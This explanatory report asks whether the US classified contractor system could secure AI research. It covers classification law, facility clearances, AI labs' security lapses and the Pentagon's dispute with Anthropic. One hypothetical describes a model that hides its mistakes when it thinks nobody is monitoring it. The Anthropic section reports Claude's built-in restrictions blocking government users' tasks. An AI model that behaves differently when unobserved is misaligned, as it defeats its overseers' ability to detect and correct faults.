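# The US classified contractor system as a model for securing AI research

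## What is the National Industrial Security Program, and why consider it for AI?

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) is the US government's system for letting companies, universities and other outside organisations work with classified information. Its members range from the largest defence firms to one-person businesses with a single classified contract. Before granting access, the government decides whether the organisation is fit to have the information, then does the same for each employee who will handle it. Officials also approve the rooms and computers used for the work, and return to inspect them. The programme's operating manual, known as the NISPOM rule, contains these rules and has been a binding federal regulation since 2021.

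Since 2024, some researchers and policy writers have argued that AI developers should be part of this system or one modelled on it. Some of the terms involved sound stronger than what they describe, so defining them first makes the argument easier to judge.

### What a clearance is

Information becomes classified when a government official with written authority to classify decides that its disclosure would damage national security. The level depends on how severe the damage would be. The current text of the rule, eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), reserves Confidential for information whose disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause damage" and Secret for "serious damage". Top Secret, the highest level, is for "exceptionally grave damage", a phrase from the executive order on classification. At every level, the official must be able to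 identify or describe the harm. Contractors cannot make these decisions, but they must apply existing decisions to new documents. For example, an engineer who paraphrases a Secret report in a memo has to mark the memo Secret too.

Some material carries restrictions beyond those of its classification level, including data on nuclear weapons design and intelligence about sources and methods. People may handle such intelligence only in a specially built and guarded room called a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). Proposals for securing AI often mention SCIFs.

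A facility clearance is the government's finding that an organisation, such as a company or university, is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. The organisation needs a separate approval to store that information. A personnel clearance is the equivalent finding about an individual. Neither clearance is enough to give someone access to a particular document. Whoever holds the document must also decide that the person asking needs it for a task on a classified contract, a test called need-to-know. For example, a cleared engineer who works only on radar is not entitled to see documents from the same company's satellite project.

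### Where the programme came from and who runs it

Until the 1990s an estimated 21 agencies each made their own rules for contractors, according to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that turned the manual into a regulation. Even the type of safe required for the same document could differ from one contract to the next. In April 1990 President George H. W. Bush told the National Security Council to look into a single programme that would protect secrets better and cost less. Executive Order 12829 created the programme in 1993. For most of its life the manual was a Defense Department document that bound companies through their contracts. The department published it as a regulation in December 2020, effective February 2021, and contractors had six months to comply with most of it. The new version also required cleared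 staff to report foreign travel and foreign contacts, among other things.

Several agencies share authority over the programme. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees policy and reports to the President. The Defense Department (called the Department of War in many documents since September 2025) is the executive agent, which issues the manual and provides security services to other agencies that sign up for them. Under the current rule, five agencies hold security responsibility: the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Older accounts list four, without Homeland Security, which joined in 2015, and with the CIA in place of the intelligence director's office, which Congress created in 2004. The split would matter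 for AI because the Department of Energy clears and inspects its own contractors, so an AI programme run from its national laboratories would answer to a different security office from one run by the Pentagon.

In practice most contractors deal with one body, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which the Defense Department formed in 2019 by merging three organisations. The best recent account of its size is *Industrial Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It reports that DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, 5,500 classified computer systems, and an estimated 90 to 95 percent of all classified federal contracts. DCSA does this work for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies. In fiscal year 2025 it had 479 people working on industrial security and spent $163.2 million. Of those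 people, 329 worked in the field, or roughly one for every 38 facilities.

### One guarded site, or many performers

The argument for applying this to AI starts with where the work would happen. Some proposals call for a single project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites that call and examines a version in which the government takes direct control of all AGI development.

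A government effort could also look like most federal research, in which agencies pay many companies, university groups and laboratories to carry out parts of a programme. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which opposes a race to AGI, proposes a national investment in AI for science run jointly by the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The last two mostly fund work in outside laboratories. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the President told the Secretary of Energy to develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission, including by working with private firms.

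Spreading the work across more performers gives spies more places to steal it from. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign intelligence service has a 2 percent chance in a given year of getting into any one well-run site. If 50 sites hold the same secret and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses it that year is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 percent. This overstates the risk if the performers hold different pieces of the work, and need-to-know rules exist to keep those pieces apart. But AI is hard to split up in this way. The model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, are a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. A valuable training method may be short enough to explain in one conversation.

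The contractor system offers a precedent at the right scale, since it already supervises thousands of separate organisations under one set of rules. Those rules treat a research grant that requires classified access just like a contract, so the system could cover university groups without new law. However, it protects only classified information. It does not cover a company that trains a model with its own money for its own customers, and the government has only narrow legal authority to classify such work.

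Events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 show why people are looking for a model for securing AI research. In October federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, citing five people familiar with the company, that staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. The sources said OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work, including model weights, is kept elsewhere under strict controls. If the sources' account is right, the company lacked a working need-to-know rule.

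### Who wants AI developers inside

Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the most sweeping demand and one of the earliest. It calls for "all research personnel working from a SCIF" and for "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances". Aschenbrenner argues that only the government can investigate employees that deeply and threaten prison for leaks. He answers the complaint that this would slow American laboratories by arguing that keeping a lead at 90 percent of full speed is better than having no lead because everything has been stolen. This comparison assumes a 10 percent slowdown, which nobody has measured, and that thieves would get everything at once. If secrecy halved the pace and spies were getting only part of the research, looser security could preserve more of the lead.

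In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) proposes sorting models by danger and leaving most of them alone. Arnold has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, but for the highest tier wants government-audited data centres, "federal vetting and clearance" for staff, and a new classification system under which the models, and the techniques for making them, would count as state secrets. Arnold does not claim that today's classification categories would be enough. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the Atomic Energy Act, which controls nuclear weapons data, "a ready precedent for securitizing sensitive AI research". Under this approach, agencies would have authority to classify certain kinds of AI research even when the researchers work outside government.

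*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing the NISP itself. Written by staff of the security firm Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others, it draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. It suggests helping AI companies to obtain and sustain facility clearances through DCSA, because a laboratory without cleared people cannot bid on classified contracts or receive classified warnings about who is attacking it. It also suggests a lighter option, in which investigators would run selected parts of a clearance check, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The experts ranked better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of the ten most important priorities, so the paper is not evidence of strong demand for clearances.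 The paper discloses that Irregular sells security services to AI laboratories.

The companies have asked for less. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, asked the White House to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals to aid collaboration" and to set up classified channels between laboratories and intelligence agencies. Under that plan, some employees would hold clearances so that the government could warn them of threats, but the research would stay unclassified. The White House went about as far in June 2026, when it issued a memorandum directing agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". These may include help with vetting staff and technical support like that given to defence firms. The memorandum does not order any company to join, and it does not mention facility clearances.

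*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is one group's attempt to build a private equivalent. It is named after Security Level 5, the highest level on a RAND scale, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The standard sorts employees into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each tier. It describes the result as the best feasible private approximation of government clearances, but says companies may still need classified contracts or new legal powers to meet the threat. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* had already proposed a national programme to reach that level, with personnel security as one of its main parts.

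### The case against

Much of the opposition concerns the effect on researchers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes what clearance would mean for a typical AI researcher: questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, approval before travelling to a conference abroad, and perhaps a working life inside a SCIF. It predicts that such rules would "severely impact recruitment and retention, and the speed of R&D". The same paper favours a US-led project with very strict security, so its warning is more persuasive than the same claim from a lobbyist, though it is still a forecast. Gekker and colleagues give a similar warning about their own proposal.

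There is a little direct evidence. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) surveyed 111 people at commercial AI firms. One respondent reported losing 12 job candidates after they learned that the firm had a federal small-business research award. The candidates objected to military uses of AI as such, so faster or gentler vetting would not have kept them.

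Foreign staff are a larger problem. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July 2026, cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are US citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share, but still a large number of people. The article recommends technology control plans instead, which are written procedures that exporters of sensitive technology have used for decades to govern which employees may see what. Most staff would get a basic check, and the few who could move raw model weights would face something close to a clearance investigation.

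On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a blunter rule on Anthropic, requiring a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, including people already in the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and it cut off its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

Small firms also complain about lacking clearances. Among the AI firms that answered an optional question in the 2025 survey about working with the Defense Department, about 41 percent picked lack of a security or facility clearance. Larger companies can pay for security staff and wait for approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar advantage in the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing advanced models, which big companies had read and open-source developers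 mostly had not. Those rules have nothing to do with clearances, but security requirements that only cleared firms could read would also favor big companies.

AI companies may not protect themselves well enough, even if they have the most to lose. They have started spending on security. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, against 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, while OpenAI went from nine to 22 in a year. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI now has turnstiles and walled-off areas in its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. These efforts show that the companies are worried, but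 not that the measures work. The competitive pressure that makes the companies' secrets valuable also discourages them from slowing down to protect those secrets. Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, quoted by AsiaOne, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

The government's own security record is also flawed, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges. His essay lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government among the successes of foreign spies. Those files came from the Office of Personnel Management, whose background investigations bureau is now part of DCSA. Clearing thousands of AI researchers would require compiling a similar file on each of them.

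## Which AI research can the government classify?

The government can classify AI research that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. It generally cannot classify a model that a company trains with its own money, although there is an exception for nuclear weapons information. The NISPOM rule protects only classified information, so the contractor system would cover very little of the work of an AI company that sells mainly to the public.

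### Whose information it is

Executive Order 13526, issued by the Obama administration in 2009, still governs most classification. It allows an official to classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify and be able to describe the harm that disclosure could cause. The information must fall into one of eight subject categories, and the government must own it, control it, or have produced it, either directly or through someone working for the government.

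AI research easily fits the categories of information that can be classified, which include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. The condition about ownership is the obstacle. If a company uses its own staff and computers to train a model that can find flaws in military software, the model is still the company's information, even though it may be dangerous.

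It is less clear whether the government can classify joint work. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by the think tank CSIS, describes $150 million that Congress gave the Department of Energy through 2026 to build AI models with industry. If a national laboratory supplies the data and the supercomputer for such a model, the government has arguably produced part of it. The order also does not define "control", so an aggressive official could argue that a government licence or a right to restrict access is enough. No court appears to have tested that argument on model weights.

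The order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, and it defines "damage" as harm to national defence or foreign relations. Keeping American companies ahead of foreign ones could therefore justify classification only if it had some link to defence. Officials may not classify basic scientific research unless it is "clearly related to the national security", and they must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it.

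For universities, the more important policy is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985. It holds that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to proprietary research and product development. An agency that thinks federally funded fundamental research needs secrecy is supposed to classify it, preferably before making the award, instead of attaching informal restrictions to an unclassified grant. Much academic AI research fits the definition, but the training methods that leading companies keep to themselves do not. NSDD-189 therefore gives those companies no protection, though they rarely need it because the government does not own their methods.

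### Nuclear data, patents and the First Amendment

The Atomic Energy Act covers "restricted data", meaning information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

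Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* applies the doctrine to language models. If a company publishes a model's weights and users can extract weapon design information from them, the weights might be restricted data. If the company keeps the weights private and filters what the model produces, perhaps only an unfiltered answer would be. The paper's main precedent is a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer had worked from public sources and interviews, and the government argued that the danger came from combining them, which a language model can also do for anyone who asks.

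This precedent is limited because no higher court ruled on the doctrine. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. Criminal liability also requires intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Officials have rarely used the power on private work. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that they had classified SILEX, a privately developed uranium enrichment process. It first called the case unique, then issued a correction because the Energy Department's head of classification recalled at least one other, which also used lasers to separate isotopes. The Act covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to a privately trained model that could help design a virus or break into a power grid.

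The government can also use patent law to keep research secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an agency that thinks publishing a patent application would harm national security can have the Patent Office issue a secrecy order, even if the government had no part in the invention. The order lasts a year, the agency can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. Anyone who violates it can face up to two years in prison. But a company that keeps a training method as a trade secret files no application for an agency to review.

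Congress could pass a broader law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it would have to, because courts expect agencies to have clear authority from Congress before they make decisions this important. They also expect a free speech dispute, because they consider a ban on publishing by private researchers a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They base this partly on a 1990s dispute over encryption software, in which judges treated human-readable code as speech but did not extend that treatment to code that only machines read. The courts never finally settled that question. If Mark and Scher are right, the government would find it easier to restrict the release of a model than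 to stop a researcher from explaining how to train one.

The contractor system mostly avoids this problem because people join it voluntarily. Cleared employees sign nondisclosure agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without review, even though the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. An AI researcher who signed a similar agreement would have far weaker grounds to object than one who had never dealt with the government.

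### How a contract carries classification to a performer

Officials use written documents to tell a research organization what is classified. The first is a classification guide, which lists the parts of a subject that officials have decided to classify, with a level and a duration for each. A guide for an AI system that identifies submarines might classify the system's error rate against a particular submarine as Secret but leave the project's existence unclassified. A senior official must approve each guide personally and in writing.

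The agency then attaches form DD 254, a contract security classification specification, to the contract to identify the classified elements that the performer will handle. If a classified contract arrives without this form, the performer has to notify the agency, and then its security agency if it gets no response. The performer's own employees then mark new documents by checking them against the guide or the classified source they used, and put their names on the documents. They need training in this at least every two years.

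Much therefore depends on the quality of the guide. An AI project produces weights, training code, test scores, failed experiments and logs, and an old guide for sonar data might mention none of them. A performer that thinks the agency has classified too much can challenge the decision. Under the rule on eCFR, it can ask its security agency for help if it has no written answer after 60 days, and can appeal to an interagency panel if it still has none after 120 days. Meanwhile it must protect the information at the higher of the two levels in dispute, and 120 days can be most of the time that an AI result stays useful.

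The rule has a separate route for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The Department of Homeland Security can clear selected employees and share classified information about cyber threats with them, without a classified contract. The department takes on most of the duties that a contractor's security officer would normally perform. CSIS recommends formally designating leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would strengthen their case for this kind of help. This route would suit a company that wants only the kind of threat warnings Anthropic asked for in 2025, but it would not make the company's models classified or require anyone to guard them as classified information.

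### One laboratory, three kinds of work

Suppose a laboratory trains a general model with investors' money. It also has an unclassified National Science Foundation grant to study how such models store facts, and a Navy contract with a DD 254 to adapt its model to classified sonar recordings. The rule would probably apply to each project as follows.

| Part of the work | Does the rule cover it? | Why |
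|---|---|---|
| Weights of the general model, on the laboratory's own computers | No | The laboratory made them for itself |
| A copy of those weights on a classified computer | In practice, yes | Staff treat files on a classified system as classified until a reviewer releases them |
| Training code from before the Navy contract | No | It is private property and contains nothing classified |
| Findings from the grant | Normally no | They are fundamental research that the agency left unclassified |
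| Weights after training on the recordings | Almost certainly | The laboratory made them for the Navy from classified data |
| New code and findings from the Navy project | Some of them | The answer depends on the guide and on what they reveal |

An employee must mark new material as classified if it restates classified information or generates it "in new form". The rule's drafters did not have model weights in mind, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the adapted weights. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and nobody can reliably inspect billions of numbers to prove that a particular sonar recording is absent, so a cautious official would classify the whole file.

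That would still leave the laboratory's most valuable property, the weights of its general model, outside the system. The Navy's model is those weights plus the changes from the sonar training, and only the changes depend on classified data. A foreign government that wanted a strong general-purpose model would not need the Navy's guarded copy. It could steal the original weights from the laboratory's ordinary computers.

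Findings are harder to separate than files. An engineer on the Navy project might discover a better way to train on noisy data. If the guide does not cover training methods and the discovery reveals nothing about the recordings, the engineer can probably use it in the commercial business after a review. If the guide does cover the method, using it commercially would be a security violation, even though a competitor might publish the same idea next month.

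The law is also unclear about whether the government can classify an unexpected discovery made in unclassified work. Suppose the grant team finds a technique with an obvious military use. Under the executive order, grantees who think something needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. The NISPOM rule is narrower. Under it, information that a cleared contractor develops outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. The order has no such requirement. If the team had never seen anything classified, an official who wanted to classify the technique could cite the order, and the laboratory could cite the rule in response. The official would also have to show that the government owns or controls the technique, or that the team produced it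 for the government, and a grant makes that arguable.

### Publication and outside scrutiny

Once research is classified, the researchers cannot publish it or present it at an open conference. Officials normally set a declassification date ten years ahead, but can choose one up to 25 years ahead. As of 2026, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is less than ten years old. If classified information leaks, cleared staff must keep protecting it, and the company must notify its security agency if an employee downloads the leaked copy. Several AI teams often find the same thing within months of each other, so cleared researchers could end up unable to discuss methods that everyone else was using.

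Secrecy of this kind has worked before. Mark and Scher recount how physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld results on nuclear fission before the US government required secrecy. One unpublished measurement suggested that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The example supports keeping a specific result secret when rivals need it but don't have it, and few people can reproduce it. AI has many more researchers, and most of them already know the basic methods.

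Classification would also weaken outside checks. The executive order ties need-to-know to "a lawful and authorized governmental function", so an academic who wants to repeat a safety test would not qualify unless an agency arranged it. Only people with authorised access can formally challenge a document's classification, although outsiders can ask an agency to review it for declassification. The order forbids classification to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but an outsider who cannot see the document would find it hard to detect either.

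Classification could seriously affect safety research because military and commercial models may be built on the same base model. Suppose a cleared team finds that a model hides its mistakes when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. If the military relies on that model, officials could classify the finding as a vulnerability of a national security system. Millions of people might be using a commercial version with the same flaw, and the team could not warn them without permission.

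Some safety work may depend on help from officials who know the secrets. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and to advise developers on how to test for them. They add that private conversations with officials may work for a few big companies but not for smaller ones.

The government has so far preferred to classify its own tests of AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) orders a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government early access to these models, and the order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. The models stay unclassified, but outside researchers cannot check the quality of the tests.

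### AI companies on classified networks

Several leading AI companies already do some classified work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts to develop AI for national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). For a time, the military's classified systems depended on Anthropic's Claude alone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that relying on one supplier had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind. By September 2026, Michael said, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Users of Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, could now use OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

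These arrangements are separate from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for unclassified work. GenAI.mil has offered ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini since the end of August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). A company can supply GenAI.mil without putting its model on a classified network.

The main condition for military work is that the Pentagon must be able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that it also requested "minimal refusal rates", based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. The June 2026 White House memorandum requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a model the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's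 knowledge and approval. Agencies must also bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers, which reduces the military's dependence on any one company but puts more companies in contact with classified work.

### What happened to Anthropic

Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed, Anthropic refused, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal court in California ruled against the designation under one law. The other designation rests on a 2018 statute that lets an agency stop buying a supplier's information technology and bar its contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency.

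On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on evidence that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation already under way. The judges held that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a fair chance to respond. They also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

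Much of the disagreement is about what the statute means by "supply chain risk". Its definition begins with sabotage and maliciously introduced functions, then adds the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. That phrase could cover a supplier that openly limits what its own product will do, or, read alongside sabotage, it could cover only hidden or hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count against them.

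Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. The designation still stood when the article was published on November 20.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since a commander cannot plan around software that may refuse an order. But the remedy went well beyond ending one contract, and the case involved no finding that Anthropic had lost a secret or mishandled classified information. A company can follow every security rule and still lose its government business over a disagreement about how the government may use its product. The White House memorandum widens this risk by directing agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that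 repeatedly act against its policies, even those on which the companies are only subcontractors. Waivers can last at most a year.

Anthropic could absorb the loss partly because it had built Claude with private money, so it still owned the model and could sell it elsewhere. One US official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home because it was so much more productive than the government's tools. A laboratory that had moved most of its research into classified contracts would be more exposed. When a classified contract ends, the contractor must return the government's material and hand over any deliverables. It may normally keep copies for two years, but the agency can refuse this. The laboratory's researchers could then lose access to their own results, and they could not take the classified ones to another customer.

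## How does an AI company or university get a facility clearance?

An AI company or university cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government office or a cleared contractor has to request it and show that the organisation needs classified information for particular work. DCSA then looks at who owns and runs the organisation, investigates a few of its leaders, and decides. It charges no fee and does not publish an average processing time. Companies with foreign investors, which include several of the largest AI developers, may wait 40 weeks or more for the ownership review alone.

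### Finding a sponsor

A sponsor can request a clearance as soon as the organisation needs classified access, even if it is still competing for the contract. In *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide for employers of cleared staff, Jones describes the top five reasons DCSA gave in 2022 for rejecting requests. One was that the request showed no obvious need for classified access. Another was that the sponsor asked for access before the award when the competition did not require it. The other three were paperwork errors, such as an incorrect DD 254.

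DCSA also turns away companies whose employees need only a background check, for example to enter a military base. So a contract to sell the Pentagon a chatbot for unclassified work would not qualify a company for a facility clearance, even if a foreign government badly wanted the company's model weights.

Newcomers need a sponsor to get a clearance, but a sponsor with a deadline would usually rather pick a company that already has one. The rules help a little. A company may bid for classified work without a clearance if preparing the bid involves no classified information, and a main contractor that wants an uncleared subcontractor must ask the government to start the clearance process. But the main contractor can avoid the wait by choosing a cleared rival. A clearance also lasts only as long as the company needs it, so if a start-up loses its only classified contract, DCSA can terminate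 the clearance, and the start-up must find another sponsor.

Government offices could sponsor more newcomers themselves, but MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), which the Pentagon paid for, found that they are often unwilling to or do not understand how. They also rarely supply a DD 254 while companies are still bidding, so a newcomer may not know what clearance it will need.

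MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, says its findings are based on the experience of 6,734 companies, including the members and clients of 35 trade groups and security service providers. It collected data from 105 organisations, including 12 academic institutions and five companies from outside the traditional defence industry. It interviewed few officials because it wanted the industry's view. The study is good evidence of what contractors find difficult, but weaker evidence of how often each problem occurs or who is to blame.

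### The officers and the paperwork

Once DCSA accepts a sponsor's request, it sends the organisation a welcome email. From the date of that email, the organisation has 20 calendar days to submit its forms and governance documents, and 45 calendar days to submit its leaders' fingerprints and requests for background investigations.

The rule on eCFR requires three officers:

- The senior management official is accountable for the site's operations and cannot delegate that accountability.
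- The facility security officer runs the security programme.
- The insider threat official runs a programme to spot employees who might steal or leak information.

All three must hold personnel clearances at the level of the facility clearance and, with rare exceptions, be US citizens. One person may fill more than one role, which helps small firms. An organisation that handles classified information on its own computers must also appoint a security manager for those systems. MITRE recommends making that person a required key manager, because a company can currently get its clearance without a cleared cybersecurity lead.

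Key managers are the people who can affect the organisation's decisions. Besides the three officers, they include anyone with a majority stake and anyone with "direct or indirect authority" over management or classified work. Jones points out that an investor with a veto on the board would count. DCSA decides whether each key manager needs a clearance or may be excluded from classified information. To exclude someone, the governing board must formally declare that the person will have no access and cannot adversely affect the organisation's classified work.

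That declaration could be awkward for an AI company. A passive investor is easy to exclude, but a chief scientist who chooses research directions, assigns computing power and decides which teams grow obviously influences a classified project, even without reading any classified documents.

The organisation also signs a security agreement with the government, form DD 441, in which it promises to follow the NISPOM rule and accept inspections. The agreement does not commit the government to paying for this, although a separate contract can cover security costs.

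The remaining paperwork is mostly about ownership. The organisation must draw a chart of the companies above it, up to whoever controls the ultimate parent. It must also complete the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests (SF 328), which covers foreign shareholders, contracts and other ties. Many applicants mistakenly send a staff chart instead of an ownership chart. The ownership chart may be harder to draw for a start-up backed by several venture funds, because it has to find out who controls each fund. MITRE recommends training DCSA staff in venture capital and private equity structures.

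### Keeping the clearance

To approve the clearance, DCSA must find that the organisation exists under US or tribal law, is located in the United States, has a record of lawful conduct, and is not under unacceptable foreign control. It can also refuse if it considers the organisation too great a risk to national security. DCSA can, at its discretion, grant an interim clearance before completing every investigation. According to Jones, DCSA's 2021 handbook ruled out interim clearances for companies with unresolved foreign ownership.

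A cleared organisation must report changes in its ownership, key managers, name or address, and any material change in its foreign ties. When it starts negotiating a merger with or sale to a foreign buyer, it must tell DCSA and include a plan for limiting the buyer's power. An AI start-up that raises money every year and replaces directors as it grows would have to file such reports often. MITRE's interviewees complained that DCSA's software locks a company's record while staff review one change, which holds up the next.

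DCSA's two main penalties are invalidating a clearance and revoking it. If it invalidates a clearance, the organisation cannot win new classified contracts, but may continue existing ones with the agency's consent. If it revokes the clearance, the organisation loses access and must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Jones, citing DCSA's budget documents, reports 24 invalidations and no revocations in fiscal year 2025. That is about one invalidation for every 500 cleared facilities. The low figure could reflect good compliance or a reluctance to punish.

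### How long it takes and what it costs

DCSA tells applicants that it "is unable to provide a timeline". According to its budget, it issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal year 2025 and had 247 cases pending, down from 482 two reports earlier. Dividing the pending cases by the yearly output suggests a wait of about 11 weeks. Jones has some reason to call this kind of calculation "invented arithmetic", because it works only if the queue is steady and the 247 include every case that DCSA has sent back for correction.

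In December 2025 DCSA said that it received roughly 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance packages a year and returned 67 percent of them because something was missing or incomplete. The usual problems were in ownership charts, answers on the foreign-interests certificate, and lists of key managers that contradicted the company's own governance documents.

According to 2023 DCSA figures reported by JD Supra, a typical package for a new or upgraded clearance was already going through review 2.5 times, and DCSA rejected 70 percent. The two percentages count different things, so they do not show an improvement. Newcomers may also struggle to learn what went wrong, because under DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023), staff who reject a sponsor's request notify the company but refer the company to the sponsor for details.

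Better software could catch many of these errors. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been developing TurboFCL, which helps companies prepare their packages. ISI Defense's *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck* argues that contractors cause much of the delay by submitting poor packages. ISI has an interest in this explanation because DARPA chose it to build package-checking software, but the rate at which DCSA returns packages supports the explanation.

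Even with a perfect application package, a facility clearance may be delayed while key managers wait for their own clearances. In September 2026, ClearanceJobs reported an average of 243 days for Top Secret cases. An organisation can avoid this wait by choosing officers who already hold a clearance, which is easier for large firms than for a start-up founded by academics. Budget disputes can also cause delays. On October 31, 2025, a month into a government shutdown, DCSA's *Voice of Industry* (2025) told contractors that the agency would begin processing facility clearances for work exempt from the shutdown.

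DCSA plans to use a new computer system to vet organisations much faster. Its June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026), sets targets of vetting 90 percent of organisations, including their foreign ties, within 14 days of receiving a package, and the rest within 30. The system is due to be fully working by the end of fiscal year 2027 under the plan, but Jones says that GAO reported in April that the part for facility clearances was not due until fiscal 2028. A full investigation of an uncleared founder would also take longer than 14 days at anything like the current speed.

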